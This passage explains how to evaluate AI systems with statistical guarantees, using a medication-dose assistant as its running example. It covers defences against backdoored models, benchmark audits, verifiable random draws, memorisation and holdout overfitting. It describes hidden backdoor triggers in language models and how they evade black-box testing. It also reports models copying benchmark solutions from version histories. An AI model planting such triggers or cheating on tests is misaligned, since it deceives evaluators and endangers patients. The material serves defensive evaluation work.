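for all $x$ and $y$. Parity functions satisfy this if adding two cases means switching on the inputs that are on in exactly one of them, and if two odd answers add up to an even one. The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random, asks the system about $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and checks whether the three answers fit together. Nobody has to know the right answers.

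Bellare and colleagues proved in 1996 that if a system disagrees with every parity function on at least a share ε of inputs, each check fails with probability at least ε. Passing 299 checks therefore shows with 95% confidence that the system disagrees with some parity function on at most 1% of inputs, but that function could be the wrong one. If it is, the system gets at least 49% of inputs wrong and would pass 20 random items with known answers only about once in 700,000 tries. The tester therefore needs 20 known answers instead of the 299 needed for ordinary random testing.

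The same relation can repair the remaining errors. To get an answer for $x$, pick a random $r$, ask the system about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is uniformly random, whatever $x$ is. If the system is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time for every $x$, and a majority vote over several values of $r$ makes it more reliable. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to reach any chosen confidence efficiently.

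Self-correction therefore defeats the hidden run. The chance that either $x+r$ or $r$ falls among the 1,001 bad cases is less than two in a billion, even if $x$ is one of them. The tester still hasn't found the run, but users of the corrected system are very unlikely to be affected by it. (The system must answer each question separately, without remembering the earlier ones.)

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to backdoors. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add 37 and 48 modulo 100 with the random number 90, the corrected program computes $37 + 90 = 27$ and $48 - 90 = 58$, then $27 + 58 = 85$. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. For large $n$, the majority answer from 101 repeats is right about 99% of the time.

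The example relies on the errors being in random places. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum that starts with 37, and then the first step would always fail. The paper's main results hold even for a malicious model, provided the correct answers nearly follow a suitable rule, such as a linear or polynomial function. The method guarantees that the corrected answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that every answer is correct.

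For the dose assistant, this could work with a drug whose dose is proportional to weight. The doses for 10 kg and 13 kg patients should then add up to the dose for a 23 kg patient. But many real rules are less regular. If a drug's dose is 10 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 500 mg, two 30 kg patients should get 300 mg each and a 60 kg patient should get 500 mg, so the check would reject a correct assistant. Most questions people ask language models have no known relation of this kind.

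### Looking inside and watching the system in use

A tester who can read the system's internal activations may be able to recognise a trigger without causing the bad behaviour. Srivastava analyses a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and predicts whether the system is in its trigger state. If $\alpha_1$ is the share of trigger inputs it recognises and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs it correctly leaves unflagged, its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. He claims that to estimate the failure rate in use to within a margin $e$, with error probability δ, it is enough to have

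$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 e^2}\ln\frac{12}{\delta}$$

inputs from actual use and as many from testing. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of five percentage points and δ = 5%, this is about 62,000 of each.

The formula is unproven, because the proof loses a factor when it corrects for the probe's errors. It also requires samples from actual use, which the black-box tester in the other theorems doesn't have. Anyone with such samples could get the same precision from Hoeffding's inequality by scoring the system's answers to about 740 of them, so the probe would be useful mainly when scoring answers is expensive. The probe's accuracy also has to be known, and measuring it takes examples of the trigger, much as a red team needs positive controls.

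Monitoring the assistant in use removes the difference between test conditions and real ones. If 10% of real questions trigger the fault, scoring 29 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding it. By then patients may already have received wrong doses, so it would be safer to run the assistant on real questions for a while without showing anyone its answers. This wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose owner waits until after the release to use it.

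Developers can also rely less on the test. A short conventional program could block every dose above the drug's maximum, and someone could prove the program correct. The proof would cover such overdoses whatever the assistant does, but not doses that are too low or meant for a different drug.

### How realistic are the worst cases?

These impossibility results concern the worst system in a class, and Srivastava acknowledges that his bounds don't show that typical trained models behave this way. Some of the constructions are also far from anything developers build. Earlier work extended undetectable backdoors to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as inefficient and far from practical, and note that even the honest models in them must contain obfuscated circuits. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions,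 someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the worst case cannot arise when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure to recover the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails to plant the backdoor.

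Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs the model's weights and a supply of labelled trigger inputs, which an evaluator rarely has before release. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

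*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a related open problem: whether backdoors are easier to detect in models whose overall structure is a small circuit that calls on simpler learned parts. They might be, because most encryption requires large circuits. An answer would help with inspecting a model's internals but less with black-box testing, where a password or a hidden run is enough to hide a backdoor and needs only a small circuit.

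The worst case is worth taking seriously because the simplest faults need neither cryptography nor an attacker. A self-driving car that has rarely been tested in snow may fail there because nobody trained it well enough. Angell and colleagues' results on harmless rewording also suggest that a language model's failures can be scattered and hard to predict. Neither example shows that faults in real models are as perfectly hidden as the proofs assume, and partly hidden faults are easier to find.

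The weight to give the worst case therefore depends on who made the system and what the certificate claims. A health service that buys an assistant from a supplier it doesn't trust should assume a password could exist, and no black-box score can rule one out. Developers who controlled the training themselves may have good reasons to think nobody planted a fault. Those reasons come from their records of the data, the code and the people with access, so a certificate that relies on this evidence should list it separately from the test results.

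## Checking the finished set and keeping its guarantee valid

The proofs behind an evaluation set apply to abstract descriptions of its items, such as rows of factor values or draws from a stated distribution. But the system under test receives finished prompts, and a scoring rule compares its answers with a finished answer key. If a translator uses a Spanish word for "infant" that also covers older children, the prompt no longer matches its row, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

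### From the row to the finished prompt

In the 24-row covering array for the dose assistant, some pairs of factor values occur only once, so one badly written prompt can leave a pair uncovered. The writer has to express ten values in each row, or 240 in total. If each value has a 99% chance of being expressed correctly and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 240 are correct is about 9%.

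To find these mistakes, the builder can ask a reader who hasn't seen the rows to identify the ten values in each prompt. A program then checks pair coverage using the reader's values instead of the intended ones. Similarly, a pharmacist can work out the acceptable doses before looking at the answer key. Doing so also reveals any missing information.

### Audits of published benchmarks

Even careful builders publish many faulty items. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported problem in open-source software, and its fix must pass hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 problems from this set that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)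 reports that at least 59.4% of those 138 had serious faults. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description didn't give that name.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final judgement, and five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

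Reviews also found errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, after human review, the figure was 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

| Set | Items | How reviewers chose what to examine | Faulty items |
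|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 82, or 59.4% of those examined |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 according to the agents and researcher (27.4% of the set), 249 according to the engineers (34.1%) |
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review, then human review | 135 corrected and 12 removed (42% of the set) |

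The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. *UGMathBench* (2025), which introduces a university mathematics benchmark, reports a similar difference. It found 19 bad items (6.3%) in a sample of 300 from problems that a model had got wrong at least once, but estimated a rate of only 2.7% for the whole benchmark.

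Looking only at failures also misses items that accept wrong answers. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if the engineers were right that 34.1% of it was broken, those models must have passed at least two-fifths of the broken tasks. They may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. An audit should therefore include items that systems pass.

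Faulty items affect some conclusions more than others. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that on the corrected FrontierMath, scores were higher across the board but models ranked in much the same order. The uncorrected set was therefore still mostly reliable for comparing models, but any claim about the set's difficulty was wrong.

### What a program can check

A program can check some properties completely. It can confirm that every pair of values appears, that no two prompts are identical, and that a planted schedule satisfies all the rules of its puzzle. The schedule is a certificate of solvability, since anyone can verify it without solving the puzzle.

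A certificate shows that some answer passes, but a fair question must also give enough information to find one. SWE-bench problems come with the original human-written fix, which passes the tests. A program that checks for a passing answer would therefore have accepted the problem that required `get_annotation`, even though an equally good fix that gave the function another name would fail.

Formal mathematics has the same limit. The programming language Lean can check any proof of a statement written in it, but a person still has to judge whether the statement expresses the intended problem. For a set of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. Epoch AI warns that errors may remain in those 18.

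People also have to judge whether two differently worded prompts mean the same thing, whether a range of doses is medically right, and whether an automated grader is reliable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

Some faults will emerge after release, so the builder should decide in advance how to handle them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets such a rule for its collection of open problems. Epoch AI will remove a problem if mainly human work shows that it is unsolvable, but will count the problem as solved by AI if the resolution is mainly AI-generated. After removing or rewriting any item, the builder needs to rerun the coverage check and rescore every system on the corrected set.

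### Inspecting a random sample of items

Experts can inspect all 24 items of the covering array, or all 299 items of a random draw. With a set as large as AILuminate, which has 24,000 prompts, a builder may have the resources to inspect only a sample. Manufacturers in the same situation use acceptance sampling, in which they inspect randomly chosen parts from a batch and accept the batch if few enough are defective.

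The calculation is the one for a system's failure rate, with bad items in place of failures. If experts inspect 300 randomly chosen items and find none bad, at most about 1% of the set is bad, at 95% confidence. For 24,000 prompts, that still allows about 240 bad ones. A smaller set gets a better bound, because 300 items are a larger part of it. If $B$ of the $N$ items are bad, the chance that a sample of $n$ different items contains none of them is

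$$\frac{\binom{N-B}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If a set of $N = 1{,}000$ items contains eight bad ones, a random sample of $n = 300$ has a 5.7% chance of including none of them. With nine bad items the chance falls to 4.0%, so a clean sample shows with 95% confidence that at most eight are bad.

If the experts find one bad item in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Correcting that item barely lowers the bound, because most of the uncertainty concerns the items nobody inspected. The builder can inspect more items under a rule chosen in advance, or improve the writing process and start again with a new set.

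Inspectors also miss faults. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified in 2024. If at least 16.4% of the problems are faulty, a random sample of 17 has a 95% chance of containing a faulty one, so the faults weren't missed because too few problems were checked. If inspectors miss half of all faults, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper bound of only 2% on the fault rate, rather than 1%. The builder can estimate how many faults inspectors miss by planting known faults among the items. Inspectors who catch all of 59 randomly chosen planted faults probably catch at least 95% of faults of that kind.

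Bad items weaken the conclusion about the system too. If up to 1% of the items in a pool accept wrong answers, an assistant with a recorded failure rate below 1% on that pool could have a true failure rate of nearly 2%. To establish that 2% limit with 95% confidence overall, the builder can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two 1% limits. The builder must then inspect 368 random items and find no bad ones, and test the assistant on 368 random questions and record no failures.

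### A draw that outsiders can check

Suppose the health service picks its own random seed, the number from which a program generates the draw, and favours a supplier whose assistant fails 2% of questions. That assistant would pass 299 random questions only about once in 420 draws. But if the service already knows which questions the assistant fails, a computer can try thousands of seeds and, within seconds, find one whose draw avoids them all. Rerunning the program later would not reveal this, because that seed does produce those 299 questions.

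The remedy is to fix everything else before anyone knows the seed:

1. The service publishes the program that turns a seed into a list of questions, together with the number of questions, the scoring rule and the result that counts as a pass.
2. An independent custodian publishes a cryptographic hash of the question pool. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. The custodian first adds a long random string to the file, so that people can't confirm guesses about its contents.
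3. The supplier freezes the assistant, gives the custodian a copy and publishes a hash of its weights and settings.
4. The seed comes from a source that none of them controls, such as the first value that a named public randomness service publishes after noon on a stated later date.
5. The custodian runs the test. Afterwards, an auditor with access to the pool checks both hashes and repeats the draw.

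With the same method, people can use a random list of test points for polynomial formulas without having to trust its author, provided that any formula the author might favour is fixed before the seed is.

The parties must also announce every planned test. An assistant with a failure rate of 1% has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 separate draws, and the supplier could publish only a passing result. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, sampling strategy, target rates and decision criteria before anyone decides about release.

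A hash proves that the pool hasn't changed, but it doesn't show whether the questions are suitable, such as whether they are too easy. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect a random sample of the pool. The same problem arises in elections. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) estimates how often scanning introduces errors into the electronic records of Australian Senate ballots. According to the paper, the electoral commission apparently neither compares a large random sample of paper ballots with those records nor lets anyone else do so. The error rate therefore has to be estimated indirectly, and the estimates range from 0.01% to 0.38% per digit. One of these estimates is based on four errors in 1,510 inspected ballots and a guess about how many digits each ballot contained.

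Whoever holds the set should be independent of the developer as well as the service. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Those 50 can help check whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage, but at an accuracy near 50%, a score on so few questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

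NIST is building a more independent arrangement. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, announced in summer 2026, tests models on data they haven't seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Bordoloi (2026) reports that the tests run in an isolated environment and that outside organizations can contribute private datasets. The program starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it wouldn't yet help a buyer of dose assistants.

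If the supplier insists on running the assistant on its own servers, the procedure provides a much weaker guarantee, because the custodian can't compare the running system with the published hash and the supplier receives every question.

### Systems that have seen the items

A covering array still contains every pair after its items become public, but an assistant that has memorized the answers can pass all 24 items and still fail other questions about the same pairs. With a random draw, the upper bound on the failure rate is valid only if the system is independent of the items. If an assistant has memorized half of 300 questions, only the other 150 provide evidence about its failure rate, so the upper bound after a perfect score rises from 1% to 2%.

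OpenAI tested whether models had memorized problems from SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the solution, and had it question three other models over 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini could reproduce details of a fix, including line numbers, from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so the experiment doesn't show how much memorization raised the scores.

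Memorization and faulty items make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had added that parameter. A more capable model without this memory might well have failed.

Answers can also leak during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state clearly what systems may do.

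Builders who publish items can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the file for developers to exclude from training data. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation. If a model can reproduce the canary string, it was probably trained on the file, but a model that can't may have been trained on it too.

### Choosing a system by its scores

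A developer can overfit to a hidden set without seeing any of its items. Suppose the set has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the developer learns only the total score of each submission. The developer submits random answers 100 times. By luck, some submissions score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses every answer in the low-scoring submissions, so that all 100 now score at least 50%, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on this set, or about 71% with 500 submissions, but still only about 50% on new questions.

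People who train many versions and keep the one with the best score do something similar, though less efficiently and perhaps without noticing. The damage depends on how much each result reveals. Suppose a supplier may test ten versions of the dose assistant on the same hidden random set, learns only whether each version had a perfect score, and stops at the first success. The supplier tests a new version only if all earlier ones failed, so it could have planned all ten before the set was drawn. The union bound over ten systems requires 530 questions to catch every version with a failure rate of at least 1%, with 95% confidence.

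If the supplier instead learns the exact number of failures each time, the next version can depend on that number. There are then an enormous number of possible versions over ten rounds, and the union bound over all of them requires about 8,400 questions.

In 2015, Blum and Hardt used this idea in the Ladder, a method for running public leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can change at most 100 times no matter how many submissions arrive, which greatly limits what developers can learn. The possible error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

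The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published the same year, handles a wider range of questions. The developer has an open set, and a program keeps a hidden one. When the developer asks for a system's pass rate, the program compares the rates on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the rate on the open set, which the developer could have calculated alone. If they differ, it returns the hidden set's rate with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the comparison, so no single hidden item has much effect on the replies. When the budget runs out, the developer needs a new hidden set.

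Both methods assume the developer learns about the hidden items only through these replies, so neither protects the guarantee if the items have leaked into the training data.

### Drawing fresh items

The simplest way to renew the guarantee is to freeze the new version of the assistant and draw new items. A builder with a generator can do this easily, and the generator can even be public. A supplier who trains on millions of the generator's questions may well lower the assistant's failure rate under the generator's distribution, and a fresh draw will measure that improvement correctly. But the assistant may improve only on that kind of question, which would make its results a poorer guide to how it handles what clinicians actually ask.

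Changing the numbers in old questions is a weaker version of the same remedy. *UGMathBench* gives each problem in several versions with different numbers. Of 100 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini got wrong in at least one of three versions, it solved 44 in another version, so a single-version test could have credited it with some of those. With new numbers, a model can't rely on a memorized answer, but it can still use a memorized method. Versions of one problem are also not independent items, and the builder has to check that each new version is solvable and its answer key is correct.

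A guarantee can lapse when the system or its use changes, even without a leak or retraining. If the developer changes the assistant's instructions or the tools it can use, the result applies only to the old system. If a new hospital joins the service and asks different questions, the original distribution may no longer match actual use. The report should list the changes that would invalidate the guarantee.

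### What a report must state

A reader can't work any of this out from a score. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, devotes one of its three parts to analysing and reporting results. A clear report also specifies whether an accuracy figure refers to the fixed questions or to similar questions in general, a distinction NIST draws in AI 800-3. The International Network says that evaluators who revise a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The table shows what a report might include after the dose assistant passes 299 random questions.

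| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The failure rate of this frozen version is below 1% on questions like those in last year's log, at 95% confidence |
| Type of guarantee | One random draw for one system; it doesn't cover other assistants |
| Counts | 299 questions, one answer each, no failures |
| Dependence | Independent draws, with no shared templates |
| Item checks | Pharmacists inspected all 299 and caught all 59 planted faults |
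| Draw | Program, both hashes, source and date of the seed |
| Exposure | The custodian ran the test, and nobody had used these questions before |
| Linking assumption | Next year's questions will follow the same distribution as the log |
| End of validity | Any change to the assistant, or a new group of users |

If the guarantee covers a whole model class, the report also has to define the class and give the proof. If the set is a covering array, the report should list the factors, forbidden combinations and rows so that a reader can rerun the check.

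Kaur's template is for red-team tests that find no harm, and evaluators complete it separately for each type of harm. Besides the counts and the exact upper bound, they report the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, the procedure's success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems, and the strongest claim the results support. If test items share templates, evaluators also report a second bound from a model of the clusters.

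Most of these entries need no new measurements, yet developers rarely publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. In the template's last entry, Kaur wants the developer to declare whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark to rule out and, if so, to name the other evidence it is relying on.
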